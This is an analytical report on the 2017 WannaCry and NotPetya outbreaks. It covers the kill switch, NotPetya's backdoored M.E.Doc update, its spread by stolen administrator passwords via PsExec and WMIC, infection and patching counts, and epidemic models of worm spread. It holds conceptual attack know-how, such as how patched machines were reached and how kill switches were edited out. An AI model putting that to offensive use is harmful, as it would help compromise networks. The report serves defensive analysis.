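The kill switch also failed on machines that could not reach the domain. Many companies send web traffic through an intermediary server called a proxy, which WannaCry could not use. Microsoft suggested that their administrators make the domain answer inside their own network. It also warned them not to block the domain, as they normally would with addresses found in malware, because blocking it would let the worm run.

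Other attackers tried to reactivate WannaCry everywhere by flooding Kryptos Logic's servers with traffic, in one case from Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that had earlier taken large websites offline. The company kept the servers running. If they had failed in the first two days, new copies of WannaCry would have received no response and started encrypting files.

Altered copies with different addresses appeared about a day into the outbreak. According to Kryptos Logic, someone with basic skills had probably edited a new domain into the finished program, which doesn't require the source code. The same person could just as easily have removed the check. MalwareTech had warned on 13 May that someone might do this and urged people to patch. Researchers quickly registered the new domains, and the altered copies hardly spread. One address on Microsoft's list ended in ".test", a suffix reserved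 for experiments, so nobody could have registered it to stop a copy that used it. Defenders were lucky that nobody widely circulated a working copy without the check during those first days, when far fewer machines had the patch.

### Why Windows XP machines mostly crashed

People disagreed at the time about how much Windows XP had helped WannaCry spread. XP seemed an obvious cause because most of its users had no patch yet. Kryptos Logic tested this by running the worm on one machine in a laboratory network and observing its effect on other unpatched machines.

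A Windows 7 machine became infected after several attempts. One version of Windows XP did not become infected, and neither did a slightly newer version, though it sometimes crashed. The researchers then installed DoublePulsar on the targets themselves to make infection easier. Windows 7 again became infected, while both XP machines kept crashing and restarting. When the researchers ran the ransomware directly on XP, it encrypted the files normally, so the difficulty was in getting it onto the machine over the network.

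Windows XP had the flaw, but WannaCry's version of the exploit couldn't reliably take control of it, and a failed attack on the kernel tends to crash the whole system. The test was small, and the same team also failed to infect Windows Server 2008, which others had reported as exploited. Still, the result suggests that XP machines added little to the spread. The emergency patch of 13 May probably prevented more crashes than infections. That was still useful, because a hospital can't use a computer that keeps crashing, even if its files are intact. The patch also protected XP owners from anyone who wrote a better exploit.

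### How NotPetya arrived in a software update

NotPetya entered through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian companies used to file their taxes. Talos, Cisco's research arm, estimated that 80 percent of businesses in Ukraine used it. The attackers had added a backdoor to the program, and M.E.Doc's own update system delivered the altered version to customers.

*Analysis of TeleBots cunning backdoor* (2017), by the Slovak security company ESET, found the backdoor in three updates to the accounting program M.E.Doc, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June 2017. The backdoor collected the official registration number of each company that used the program, so the attackers could tell whose network they were in. It sent this information to M.E.Doc's real update server along with the program's usual check for new versions. On a firewall, this traffic would have looked like the program's normal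 daily contact with its maker. ESET thought it very unlikely that anyone could have built the backdoor without M.E.Doc's source code.

The Shadow Brokers coincidentally published EternalBlue on the same day, 14 April. The attackers must have been studying M.E.Doc before then, so they almost certainly had a way into Ukrainian companies without help from the leak.

Cisco investigators reached M.E.Doc's offices two days after the attack. Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* (2017) reports that they found evidence in the server's logs that someone had logged in with an administrator's stolen password and set the update server to redirect visitors to a machine the attackers controlled. The first trace of this redirection on 27 June was at 9:12 GMT and the last at 12:31. Cisco Talos saw no newly infected organisations outside that period and concluded that every installation of the malware had come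 through M.E.Doc.

No Windows patch could close this route, because the victim's own accounting software installed the malware. Customers got the backdoor by keeping that software up to date, but an update also seems to have limited an earlier attack. On 18 May the attackers used the backdoor to send out different ransomware, with little effect. ESET guesses that M.E.Doc's makers had released a clean version the day before, which the attackers did not expect, and that most customers had already installed it.

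### Why patched machines fell to NotPetya

Windows keeps in memory the login details of the people currently using a machine, so that they don't have to retype their passwords for every shared folder. A program with administrator rights can read these details. NotPetya carried a tool for this, similar to Mimikatz, a well-known password extractor. According to CrowdStrike's *NotPetya Technical Analysis*, the malware also passed the passwords it had found to each new copy of itself, so a password from one machine could still be useful several machines later.

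With an administrator's password, NotPetya copied itself to another computer through a shared folder that Windows reserves for administrators. It then started the new copy with PsExec or WMIC, two tools that IT departments use to manage computers remotely. Because the password was valid, the receiving computer treated this as an administrator installing a program. Windows was working as designed, so there was no flaw to patch.

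NotPetya was also good at finding targets. Microsoft (2017) found that on certain servers it retrieved the list of addresses assigned on the company's network and used it to find other machines. Unlike WannaCry, it did not try random addresses on the internet. Foreign companies were exposed mainly through their offices and connections in Ukraine.

NotPetya used the leaked NSA tools as its second way of spreading. If stolen passwords failed on a machine, it tried EternalBlue or EternalRomance, which exploited different flaws in the same part of Windows. MS17-010 had fixed both flaws. Gofman (2017), a security researcher at Microsoft, describes this order and reports that in his laboratory tests, NotPetya used only one stolen account besides the one it was already running under, even when memory held more. An administrator's password could therefore be on a machine without NotPetya using it.

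NotPetya had only a short time to spread from each machine, because it scheduled a restart for between ten minutes and an hour after infection. The machine was unusable after the restart.

### Whether the data could come back

NotPetya encrypted data in two layers. Before restarting the computer, it encrypted the contents of many types of file. After the restart, it showed a fake disk-check message while it encrypted the master file table, the index that records where every file on the disk is. The ransom note gave victims an "installation key" to send to the attackers.

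In ordinary ransomware, the installation ID shown to the victim contains what the attackers need to work out the decryption key. Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* found that NotPetya's ID was random data and concluded that the attackers could not have unlocked a disk even for a victim who paid. They could not have kept a table matching each ID to its key, as one reader suggested, because the malware had no means of sending them the key. CrowdStrike also found that NotPetya overwrote its copy of the disk key shortly after using it.

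A second argument for calling NotPetya a wiper is weaker. Suiche (2017), in *Petya.2017 is a wiper not a ransomware*, pointed out that NotPetya overwrote 18 sectors (small blocks) near the start of the disk without keeping a copy, while the criminal ransomware it was based on had saved them. According to SecurityWeek, Hutchins replied that those sectors are empty on any standard Windows machine. Suiche acknowledged that they were mostly unused space and called the overwriting sloppy. Kaspersky's argument doesn't depend on these sectors.

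The attackers' encryption also had mistakes that could help some victims recover their data. The disk layer combined the data with a long stream of random-looking numbers, which is safe only if the program never uses the same part of the stream twice. NotPetya used the same parts many times. Anyone who could guess some of the original data, for example because it belonged to a standard Windows file, could work out that part of the stream and use it to unlock other data encrypted with the same part.

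CrowdStrike's *Decrypting NotPetya/Petya* reports that this method restored 27,975 of the 27,984 entries in the index of a test disk. Its follow-up, *Full Decryption of Systems Encrypted by Petya/NotPetya*, reports the recovery of 995 of 1,000 files on a test disk and almost all files on several victims' disks. Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, developed a similar method and confirmed it on one victim's disk.

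These methods undo the disk-level encryption. They don't decrypt the documents, databases and other listed file types that NotPetya encrypted before the restart, for which only the attackers could have held the key. An expert also had to work on each disk, and a large company had thousands. Most victims lost whatever they had not backed up.

### A company with 1,000 machines

To illustrate how much difference the passwords made, suppose a company has 1,000 Windows 7 computers on one network, and 990 of them have the patch.

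Suppose a company has 1,000 computers and has patched the flaw that EternalBlue exploits on all but ten. If WannaCry infects one of those ten, it attacks the other 999, but EternalBlue fails on every patched machine and the worm has no other way to spread. It can infect at most ten machines, or 1 percent of the company's computers, unless somebody runs the file by hand on another.

Suppose NotPetya arrives through M.E.Doc on a patched computer in the accounts department and finds no useful password there. It can still use the exploits to infect the ten unpatched machines, where it searches the memory for passwords. If it finds the password of a support technician with administrator rights across the company, it can log in to the remaining 989 machines even though they are patched. A few might escape because they are switched off or don't accept that account.

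How likely is it to find such a password? If a technician is logged on to a share p of the machines at any time, and NotPetya reaches n machines without a password, the chance that at least one of them has a technician logged on is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The figures here are invented, and the formula treats the machines as independent:

- With technicians on 5 percent of machines and eleven machines reached, the chance is about 43 percent.
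- If all 1,000 machines have the patch, NotPetya reaches only the one in accounts, and the chance falls to 5 percent.
- If ten machines lack the patch but technicians are logged on to only 1 percent of machines, the chance is about 10 percent.

The true risk would be somewhat lower, because NotPetya needs administrator rights to read the memory on the first machine and, if Gofman's tests are representative, might use the wrong account. But the example shows that the patch still helped against NotPetya. It reduced the number of machines from which the malware could steal a password, although it did not protect a patched machine from a password stolen elsewhere.

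Microsoft's *Overview of Petya, a rapid cyberattack* mentions an organisation that had installed the patch on 97 percent of its machines and still suffered infections throughout the enterprise.

### Which defences worked against which attack

| Defence | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Patch (MS17-010) | Stops the worm from spreading to the machine | Stops the two exploits, but not stolen passwords |
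| Disabling SMB version 1 | Same effect as the patch | Same effect as the patch |
| Firewall at the network's edge | Blocks attacks from the internet, but not spread inside | Does not stop the M.E.Doc update or spread inside |
| Limits on administrator accounts | Little effect, since the exploit needs no account | Cuts off the password route, which no patch can close |
| Network separation | Confines the worm to one part of the network | Confines it too, if the barrier blocks file sharing and remote management |
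| Offline backup | Does not prevent infection, but allows recovery | Same, and paying the ransom is no alternative |

Limiting administrator accounts means, for example, that technicians don't use a powerful account for everyday work and that no single password works on every machine. Microsoft recommends concentrating on preventing password theft and advises against relying on blocking PsExec and WMIC, the tools NotPetya used to start copies of itself on other machines. IT departments need at least one tool of that kind, and an attacker with a valid password can use whichever one remains.

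Network separation is the only defence in the table that could hold back both attacks even where all the others had failed. Cisco Talos recommended that international companies give their systems in Ukraine a separate network with no more access than the business needed. Separating machines during an attack is much harder. Microsoft suggested blocking file-sharing traffic between them only very briefly, because the block could disrupt a company's own work.

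The last row specifies offline backups because WannaCry deleted the copies that Windows keeps on the same disk, and NotPetya destroyed the servers that ran many victims' backups, according to Microsoft. Some IT staff had to work from printed instructions because the recovery plan had been on a server too. At several companies, email was still running in Microsoft's cloud, but nobody could log in because the system that checked their passwords had been on the company's own network.

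### How often each route was used

The code shows every route the malware could take, but not how often it took each one. It therefore can't show how many companies WannaCry infected directly from the internet and how many through an infected machine already inside their network. Nor can it show how much of NotPetya's damage the NSA's exploits caused, which matters a good deal in deciding how far to blame the leak.

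In the NotPetya attacks that Microsoft investigated, most of the spread came from stolen logins rather than the exploits. Microsoft attributes this to organisations rushing to install MS17-010 after WannaCry, which left few machines vulnerable to the exploits. If this is right, NotPetya would have been worse had WannaCry not come first.

Microsoft's finding has another possible explanation. According to Gofman, NotPetya tried passwords first and used the exploits only where the passwords failed. Stolen logins would therefore account for most of the spread in any company where it found an administrator's password early, even if no machine there had the patch. This makes Microsoft's finding weaker evidence that patching worked than it seems. The companies Microsoft investigated may also not have been typical. Investigators could test the two explanations against logs from many victims, but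 NotPetya erased the main Windows event logs on the machines it infected.

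## Network measurements of infection and patching

Nobody knows how many computers WannaCry or NotPetya infected. Estimates of the number WannaCry hit before the kill switch range from a few hundred thousand to 2 million, and one company has published both figures. Data on which computers had the patch are even less complete, though several firms measured something close to this.

### Ways of counting machines

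Kryptos Logic's sinkhole logged the time and the sender's IP address whenever a copy of WannaCry contacted the kill-switch domain. Copies behind a company proxy never appeared in the log. The log also doesn't cover the period before Hutchins registered the domain, when the kill switch wasn't yet stopping WannaCry from encrypting files.

In a scan, a researcher's computer sends a harmless message to every public internet address and notes which ones answer. SMB, the file-sharing protocol, normally uses port 445, so an answer on that port usually means that the machine offers file sharing to the whole internet. Some scanners also test whether the machine lacks the MS17-010 patch. Most office computers are behind firewalls that block SMB, so a scan from outside can't reach them.

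Security companies also run decoy servers, or honeypots, which do no useful work and wait to be attacked. Rapid7, an American security company, compared the messages its decoys received with known exploit traffic. Most of the messages that arrived on port 445 between 12 and 14 May were attempts to exploit the flaws that MS17-010 fixed, and most of the sending addresses were new to the decoys. Because a worm attacks from machines it has already infected, the addresses it attacks from can be used to identify victims, but only those whose copy of the worm happened to pick a decoy's address.

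Antivirus products send their makers reports, called telemetry, when they block something. The reports cover machines behind firewalls, but only those of the maker's customers, and they mostly record failed attacks. Mackenzie points out in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a 2019 study for the British security company Sophos, that a machine spreading the worm can't have a working antivirus product. Infected machines are therefore largely missing from the data, and researchers have to infer their presence from attacks on neighbouring machines.

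### How many machines WannaCry hit

Kryptos Logic presumes that reporters took the usual figure of 200,000 machines from a summary of its sinkhole data, although it counted only about 100,000 addresses in the first two days. If so, the figure describes connections made after the kill switch was working, and many of the machines behind them had lost no files. *A Growing Risk Ignored*, a report by the security-rating company BitSight, cites estimates of more than 300,000.

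Counting IP addresses is a poor way to count infected machines. A company with 5,000 computers may send all its traffic through one public address, so it counts only once however many of them are infected. A laptop on a home or mobile connection may get a new address every day and be counted a dozen times. Kryptos Logic warns that frequent address changes in India could have inflated the numbers there.

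Counting connections can overstate the number of infected computers. An infected computer could contact the domain again every time it restarted, which Kryptos Logic assumed happened one to three times a day. Reinfection added far more connections. The kill switch stopped the malware but didn't patch the machine, so the next attack on it produced another connection. According to Kryptos Logic, these attacks came from machines infected earlier, which resumed attacking neighbouring machines after a restart. The attacking machines probably couldn't reach the domain, since a copy that got an answer would have shut down.

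Suppose an office has one public address, one infected computer that cannot reach the domain, and 50 unpatched computers that can. If the infected computer breaks into each of the others once a day, the sinkhole logs 700 connections from a single address in two weeks, although only one machine in the office has encrypted files. An infected laptop that restarts once a day and gets a new address each time would produce 14 connections from 14 addresses in the same two weeks.

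Connection counts from real cases were just as ambiguous. At one organisation, Kryptos Logic logged a single infection on 18 May and almost 150,000 connections by 25 May. It guessed that these came from at least 15,000 machines, and in theory from as many as 150,000.

The main published figures count quite different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 727,000 | Addresses in the sinkhole log, after filtering | About two weeks from 12 May |
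| A few hundred thousand | Machines disrupted by the ransomware (estimate, May) | Before the kill switch |
| 1 to 2 million | Machines "affected" (estimate, June) | Before the kill switch |
| 2 to 3 million | Machines broken into but not disrupted (estimate) | About two weeks after the kill switch |
| 14 to 16 million | Infections and reinfections averted (estimate) | About two weeks after the kill switch |
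| More than 60 million | Infection attempts blocked | First month |
| About 900 million | Infection attempts blocked | May to December 2017 |

Most of these figures are compatible. The 727,000 addresses could easily represent 2 to 3 million machines, and each machine could have been attacked several times. The 60 million attempts include many repeats. Kryptos Logic said the December total did not measure the number of separate machines.

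The two estimates for the hours before the kill switch are much harder to reconcile. In May Kryptos Logic thought the ransomware had disrupted a few hundred thousand machines. On 15 June its chief executive told a committee of the US House of Representatives that 1 to 2 million might have been affected. Neino (2017), in *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic*, based this on the speed of the attack, which the company had estimated from samples of later traffic. He may have meant "affected" more broadly than "disrupted", but that would explain little of the gap, because nearly every machine the worm broke into before the kill switch would also have run the ransomware.

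Both estimates project backwards from data collected after the kill switch was activated, and either could be wrong by a wide margin. The lower one seems more plausible. If the machines hit before then were behind about as many addresses as the company logged in the next two days, a total of 1 to 2 million would mean 10 to 20 damaged machines per address. That is possible, since large companies can have thousands of machines behind one address, but a total of a few hundred thousand would mean only a few per address.

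Connections to the sinkhole kept increasing long after the news coverage ended, reaching at least 100 million a month by December 2017. One cause was that companies set up new computers from old copies of Windows without the patch, and the worm reached some of them before the updates did. In July a single American cloud provider accounted for 6 million connections in two days.

The kill switch may have made this worse by hiding the infections. On 8 and 9 June, the sinkhole blocked about 275,000 infection attempts at a hospital on the US east coast, and Neino thought the hospital very likely still didn't know. An administrator whose files were intact had little reason to suspect that a worm was breaking into the network every day, or to hurry with the patch.

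### Who had the patch

Nobody has published the share of Windows computers that had the MS17-010 patch on 12 May 2017. Microsoft could probably calculate it from its update service's records, but outsiders have only indirect evidence, most of it collected after the attack.

BitSight looked at the computers of more than 35,000 companies. In March 2017, nearly half of the computers running Windows used Windows 7, and nearly 20 percent used Windows XP or Vista. These figures give only the age of the operating system, though they are sometimes taken as a measure of poor patching. A Windows 7 machine could have had every update Microsoft had issued.

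Rapid7 published scan data within about a week of the WannaCry outbreak, showing more than a million devices that answered on port 445, over 800,000 of them running Windows. Rapid7 did not test them for the flaw, but cited other researchers who had confirmed up to 30 percent of the Windows machines as vulnerable, or about 240,000. The remaining 70 percent were not all safe, because a scan can miss the flaw. Some owners must also have installed the patch in the days after WannaCry struck, so the share of machines patched on 12 May was probably lower.

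A month after the attack, Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, found 91,081 machines that were still vulnerable. Shodan's *Analyzing Post-WannaCry SMB Exposure* counted 2.3 million SMB services in all, which would make the vulnerable share about 4 percent. That share can't be compared with the earlier 30 percent, because Shodan's total includes devices running Samba, a version of SMB for Linux and similar systems. The absolute numbers are slightly more comparable, and they suggest that the number of vulnerable machines open to the internet fell by more than half in a month, if the two groups of researchers tested for the flaw in similar ways.

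Shodan also tracked the DoublePulsar backdoor. It first found about 100,000 infected services, fewer than the 200,000 machines that other scans had counted in April. The number declined slowly, then dropped sharply when WannaCry came out, and was 16,206 a month later. Shodan took the decline as a sign that people had stopped using the leaked code against machines on the open internet. Patching could also explain the drop, because administrators usually restart a machine to finish an update, and restarting also clears the backdoor.

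These scans covered only machines that anyone on the internet could reach. A smaller and more unusual source covers machines inside networks. Shortly after NotPetya, the security researcher Elad Erez released Eternal Blues, a free program that administrators could use to search their own networks for the flaw. Paganini (2017), in *Eternal Blues scanner allowed to find 50,000 EternalBlue-vulnerable host*, reports the results up to 12 July. Users had scanned more than 8 million addresses and found over 50,000 vulnerable machines, or one in nine.

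The one-in-nine proportion can't refer to all 8 million addresses, because that would mean almost 900,000 vulnerable machines. It fits if only about 450,000 of the addresses had a machine that answered, which is plausible because companies reserve far more addresses than they use. Erez also said that problems with the early version had made it miss vulnerable machines. The people who ran it had chosen to, so they were presumably more careful or more worried than most. Even so, roughly 11 percent of the machines they found were open to EternalBlue four months after the patch and two months after WannaCry. One administrator with almost 10,000 machines had only two that were unpatched. That can still be enough for NotPetya, as Microsoft's case of the company with 97 percent coverage had shown.

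### Windows 7 and the emergency patch for XP

Almost all the victims ran Windows 7, although early news reports blamed Windows XP. Sophos found Windows 7 on nearly 98 percent of infected computers over three days, based on reports from its customers' machines. Other security companies found between 65 and 95 percent. BitSight's figure of over 67 percent covered all the machines at the affected addresses, including some that merely shared an address with a victim.

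WannaCry's exploit rarely took control of Windows XP and did not work on Windows 10, so Windows 7 machines would have made up most of the victims even if the owners of every version had been equally careful about installing updates. The figures therefore don't show that Windows 7 owners were unusually bad at updating.

Microsoft had continued to write Windows XP fixes for customers who paid for what it called custom support. According to Sophos, companies with old versions of Windows would not have received the March fix unless they had signed up for this support. On 13 May, Microsoft released a free patch for XP and the original Windows 8. It could release the XP patch within a day because it apparently had the fix already.

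Sophos thought the few XP machines in its data were test machines or had caught WannaCry by some route other than the SMB exploit. Nobody seems to have counted the XP machines that crashed or the owners who installed the emergency patch.

### NotPetya and the missing machines

While NotPetya was still spreading, Microsoft's first report listed more than 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and said there were others in 64 more countries, without giving their number. Two days after the attack, Microsoft (2017) put the worldwide total at under 20,000, with more than 70 percent in Ukraine, which leaves fewer than 6,000 machines elsewhere.

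The following January, Maersk's chairman said that the company had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, apparently more than twice as many machines as Microsoft had found infected worldwide.

The two numbers can both be accurate because Microsoft was counting reports from its own security software. Microsoft's *A worthy upgrade* explains that its ransomware "encounter rate" covers only computers on which Microsoft's real-time protection blocked or detected the ransomware. The NotPetya count presumably worked in a similar way, so it would have missed machines running other companies' antivirus software, which large companies often buy. Microsoft's software also had to detect NotPetya and send a report before the malware restarted the machine, within an hour at most, and Microsoft did not release the updates needed to detect NotPetya until after the attack had begun.

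Maersk's figure of 45,000 reinstalled machines, by contrast, may overstate infections. A company that has lost control of its network may reinstall machines that were never infected, because that is quicker than checking each one. Still, it is hard to believe that most of the 45,000 were clean.

Microsoft's figure is best treated as a minimum. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*, like many reports at the time, presented it as the number of machines infected. Microsoft used it to argue that the attack had spread far less than expected, and gave the limited time before the restart as one reason. The restart must have slowed the spread somewhat, but we can't tell by how much from a count that misses most of Maersk's infected machines. A later Microsoft review said that NotPetya was less widespread than WannaCry but did more damage to the organisations it hit.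 That claim is safer because it doesn't depend on an exact total.

### The worm that would not die

Between October and December 2018, Sophos products blocked WannaCry more than 5.1 million times. This was puzzling because the kill switch still worked and hardly anyone was complaining about encrypted files.

Mackenzie found 12,481 different versions of the WannaCry file. The original appeared only 40 times, few enough that these could have been somebody's tests. He obtained 2,725 of the versions, which accounted for almost 98 percent of the detections. In every one, someone had disabled the kill switch by editing the finished program. Some edits deleted the web address or changed its last two letters, while others altered the instructions so that the worm carried on whatever answer it got.

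All 2,725 versions also had a damaged archive where the ransomware should have been. Mackenzie ran some of them, including the ten most common, and none encrypted anything. The most common version, which accounted for 29 percent of detections, first appeared on 14 May 2017, two days after the outbreak, when someone uploaded it to a public malware database.

Copies without a kill switch did eventually spread widely, as Hutchins had feared, but without working ransomware. Only these harmless copies survived, possibly because owners notice when their files are encrypted and clean the machine. A copy that only spreads can stay on a neglected computer for years.

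Mackenzie suggested that the broken versions protected their hosts a little, because working copies of WannaCry skip machines that already have the worm. But Kryptos Logic read the code as attacking any vulnerable machine, infected or not. The protection is therefore doubtful, and these machines were open to plenty of other malware anyway.

The original worm was also still active. One of the researchers who ran the sinkhole said that it had prevented about 60 million activations of the ransomware in June 2019 alone. Sophos and the sinkhole measured mostly different parts of the outbreak, because almost all the copies Sophos saw had been edited, while the sinkhole received connections only from copies that still had the original address.

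Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Sophos recorded 4.3 million detections in August 2019, far more than its monthly totals in late 2018, but warned that its number of customers had changed. Rapid7 (2019) recorded a jump in daily attacks on its decoys after it increased their number from 150 to 250. The number of distinct attackers did not rise with the attack totals, and the trend over the first months of 2019 was slightly downward.

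Attacks were still common in 2020. Rapid7's *NICER Protocol Deep Dive* (2020) reports that about 640,000 IP addresses, most of them belonging to compromised machines, contacted its SMB decoys. About 1.5 million connections from one cloud provider, Digital Ocean, involved EternalBlue. In the same year, WannaCry made up as much as 40.5 percent of the ransomware detections recorded by the security company ESET, according to IT Pro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on*.

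Kopriva (2022), in *EternalBlue 5 years after WannaCry and NotPetya*, used Shodan to find 5,565 vulnerable machines open to the internet in July 2022, 94 percent fewer than Shodan counted in June 2017. Russia and Taiwan had the most. Some of the 5,565 were decoys, and Kopriva knew of no easy way to tell which.

WannaCry was still circulating in 2026. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026) ranks it third among ransomware entries, with 5.87 percent of the customers attacked by ransomware. Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q2 2026. Non-mobile statistics* (2026) ranks it second, with 7.14 percent of 71,860 such customers, or about 5,100, behind only a catch-all label for ransomware that Kaspersky does not assign to a family.

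The figures count customers whose software blocked WannaCry, so they do not show that it is one of the most dangerous kinds of ransomware today. A worm that tries every address it can find will reach many more computers than a criminal gang that spends weeks breaking into one company. The figures also do not measure the use of EternalBlue, because other malware carries it too.

Old EternalBlue traffic is so common that people can easily blame the exploit for unrelated attacks. In May 2019 ransomware crippled Baltimore's city government, and the New York Times reported that EternalBlue had been a key part of the attack. The claim was discredited within about ten days. Dutch Ruppersberger, a Maryland congressman, said the NSA had told him it had no evidence for it, and the researcher Joe Stewart found no trace of EternalBlue in a sample of the ransomware. Even if investigators had found the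 exploit on the city's network, it could have come from one of the millions of attacks by leftover copies of WannaCry.

### How much the patch explains

The evidence that the patch protected individual machines is very strong. The code shows that it closed the vulnerability EternalBlue exploited, and field data support this. When Mackenzie checked a random selection of the computers that were reporting WannaCry in 2018, all of them lacked the patch, along with every other update from the previous two years.

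Patching alone may not explain the 94 percent fall in exposed machines, because owners also replaced old computers during those five years. Rapid7 notes that many internet providers blocked SMB traffic from outside once EternalBlue attacks became common. A blocked machine disappears from a scan even if it still has the flaw. Blocking may protect it from attacks from the internet, but not from an infected laptop in the same office.

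Nearly all the measurements began after 12 May, when WannaCry had already frightened people into patching. They can't show how many people would have patched because of Microsoft's bulletin alone, or how many had patched in the 59 days before the attack. Those early installations matter most for judging whether the patch limited WannaCry.

There was also no comparison group, because Microsoft released the patch everywhere on the same day. Comparing patched with unpatched machines doesn't solve this, since a patched machine also protects its neighbours by not passing the worm on. Some unpatched computers escaped infection in May 2017 because the machines that would have infected them had the patch, and they look the same in every count as computers that escaped by chance.

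## Models of worm spread and of keeping flaws secret

Calculation is the only way to estimate how far WannaCry would have spread if Microsoft had issued no patch by May 2017. Even a very simple model suggests that a patch not only protects the machines that have it but also slows the worm down, which leaves more time for something like the kill switch to work. Rough arithmetic also helps in judging the NSA's earlier decision to keep the SMB flaw secret for more than five years.

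### A worm that guesses addresses

Part of WannaCry tried random addresses across the internet, which has 2³² of them, or about 4.3 billion, under its older numbering system. Let s be the number of addresses that each infected machine tries per second, and N the number of vulnerable machines that the worm can reach. Each try has a chance of N/2³² of hitting a vulnerable machine. Early in the outbreak, each infected machine therefore infects others at a rate of

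r = sN/2³² per second.

Later, more and more hits land on machines that already have the worm. *Limiting Self-Propagating Malware Based on Connection Failure Behavior through Hyper-Compact Estimators* (2016) uses the standard equation for this, which in these symbols is

dI/dt = rI(1 − I/N),

where I is the number of infected machines at time t. At first the bracket is close to 1, and the number doubles every 0.69/r seconds. Growth then levels off as I approaches N. Starting from one machine, the worm reaches I machines after (1/r) × ln[I(N − 1)/(N − I)] seconds.

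There seems to be no published measurement of how fast WannaCry scanned the whole internet, so the values of s below are assumptions. Two of the values of N come from Rapid7's scans just after the outbreak, which found about 800,000 Windows machines answering on the SMB port, up to 240,000 of them vulnerable. The other two values are round numbers. The last column gives the number infected after seven hours, roughly when Hutchins registered the domain.

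| s | N | Doubling time | Time to reach 50,000 | Infected after 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800,000 | 6 minutes | 1.6 hours | All |
| 10 | 500,000 | 10 minutes | 2.6 hours | All |
| 10 | 240,000 | 21 minutes | 5.5 hours | About 200,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50 minutes | 13.7 hours | About 350 |
| 5 | 240,000 | 41 minutes | 11 hours | About 1,100 |

The rows for 500,000 and 100,000 describe the same internet before and after owners patch 80 percent of the vulnerable machines. Without the patch, the worm infects every machine it can reach before the kill switch takes effect, so the kill switch saves no machines. With the patch but no kill switch, the worm infects nearly all of the remaining 100,000 machines in about 19 hours. With both, it stops at about 350 machines. In this example it makes little sense to credit either one alone with limiting the damage, because the kill switch came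 in time only thanks to the patch.

The real outbreak was much worse than 350 machines, and the model is too sensitive to its inputs to be used to apportion credit. Halving s in the 240,000 case cuts the infections at seven hours from about 200,000 to 1,100. Starting the worm on 100 machines instead of one raises the 350 to about 26,000. The row with 200,000 infections is close to the lower estimate of the real damage partly by coincidence, since s = 10 is a guess and many real victims were behind firewalls where a random scan could not have found them.

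The direction of the effect is much more certain. A worm spreads more slowly when fewer machines are vulnerable or when infected machines scan at a lower rate. If network equipment limited each infected machine to one attempt per second, the 2.6 hours would become 26 hours.

Most of that time passes while the outbreak is still small. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* proves that, at a given infection rate, the time to a large outbreak grows only with the logarithm of the number of machines, so having ten times as many machines adds only the time needed for a little more than three doublings. In the case with 100,000 vulnerable machines, the worm needs more than eight hours to infect its first 1,000 and less than six more to reach 50,000. Defenders who wait for thousands of victims before acting have used more than half of their time.

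### When an outbreak dies out

Owners also clean infected machines or unplug them. If they remove a share m of the infected machines per second, the early growth rate falls to r − m, and the outbreak shrinks if m is larger than r. Epidemiologists express this with the basic reproduction number, R₀, which is the average number of machines that one infected machine infects while nearly all the others are still vulnerable. Here R₀ is r/m, and a large outbreak can happen only if R₀ is above 1.

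With s = 10, owners would have to remove the average infected machine within 14 minutes if 500,000 machines were vulnerable, or within 72 minutes if 100,000 were. Neither is realistic across thousands of organisations.

Each copy of WannaCry stopped scanning after 24 hours, which limited the worm's spread. At ten addresses per second, a copy would try 864,000 in that time and find one victim on average if about 5,000 vulnerable machines were in reach. Patching alone would therefore have to cover 99 percent of 500,000 machines for the worm to die out. Kopriva counted 5,565 vulnerable machines on the open internet in July 2022, so on these assumptions the number took about five years to fall close to the threshold. The true threshold is probably lower, since copies started scanning again after a restart.

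The kill switch could curb the worm in an afternoon, while patching took years, because a machine that could reach the domain no longer passed the worm on. Most of the machines that could not reach the domain were behind company proxies, where a random scan usually could not find them. This may be why the kill switch could end the outbreak on the open internet while the worm kept spreading inside some offices.

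Patches that people installed during the outbreak probably slowed WannaCry much less than those already in place on 12 May. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* leaves out the patching of healthy machines because it is often far slower than the worm. That was surely true of WannaCry's first seven hours.

### A model fitted to WannaCry in the laboratory

Researchers have fitted a model to WannaCry, but only on a small network. For *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022) used 15 recordings of the worm's traffic between virtual machines running a vulnerable version of Windows. The pauses between attacks from the same machine were very irregular, so they added a dormant state to the model's usual healthy, infected and recovered states.

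In their model, an infected machine infects others at rate β, recovers at rate μ, and sometimes goes dormant temporarily. Since a dormant machine always becomes active again, it still spends an average total of 1/μ attacking, however often it pauses. R₀ is therefore β/μ with or without dormancy, so the pauses slow an outbreak but don't affect whether one occurs.

*Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks* (2022) compares this model with three standard ones, using a score that falls with a closer fit and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better. For a version of the worm with four scanning threads and half a second between scans, the model with dormancy scored −166 and the best of the others scored −45. The model with dormancy had the lowest score for almost every version.

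This is good evidence about how the worm behaved from minute to minute, but it can't be used to answer the question about the patch. The researchers assumed that no machine was immune, and the network had only about 35 machines, judging by the paper's statement that seven infections were 20 percent.

### Inside a company, and NotPetya

*Worm Epidemics in Wireless Adhoc Networks* (2007) distinguishes worms that pick targets from the whole internet from those that scan their own neighbourhood. WannaCry did both, and the formula covers only the random part. With 500,000 vulnerable machines worldwide, about one random try in 8,600 succeeds. On an office network with 254 addresses and 50 vulnerable machines, about one try in five succeeds. The worm can find all 50 machines in seconds, though each break-in takes a little longer, and then it has no neighbours left to infect. A realistic model would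 need to combine fast outbreaks inside thousands of networks with slow jumps between them, and the companies would have to provide the data.

Within a network, the layout matters as much as the number of machines. Chernikova's team suggest that defenders remove connections to reduce the network's leading eigenvalue, which measures how easily an infection can spread. The eigenvalue is 999 for 1,000 machines that can all contact each other. Splitting them into ten separate groups of 100 lowers it to 99, so the worm needs to be about ten times as infectious, relative to the rate at which infections are removed, to keep spreading.

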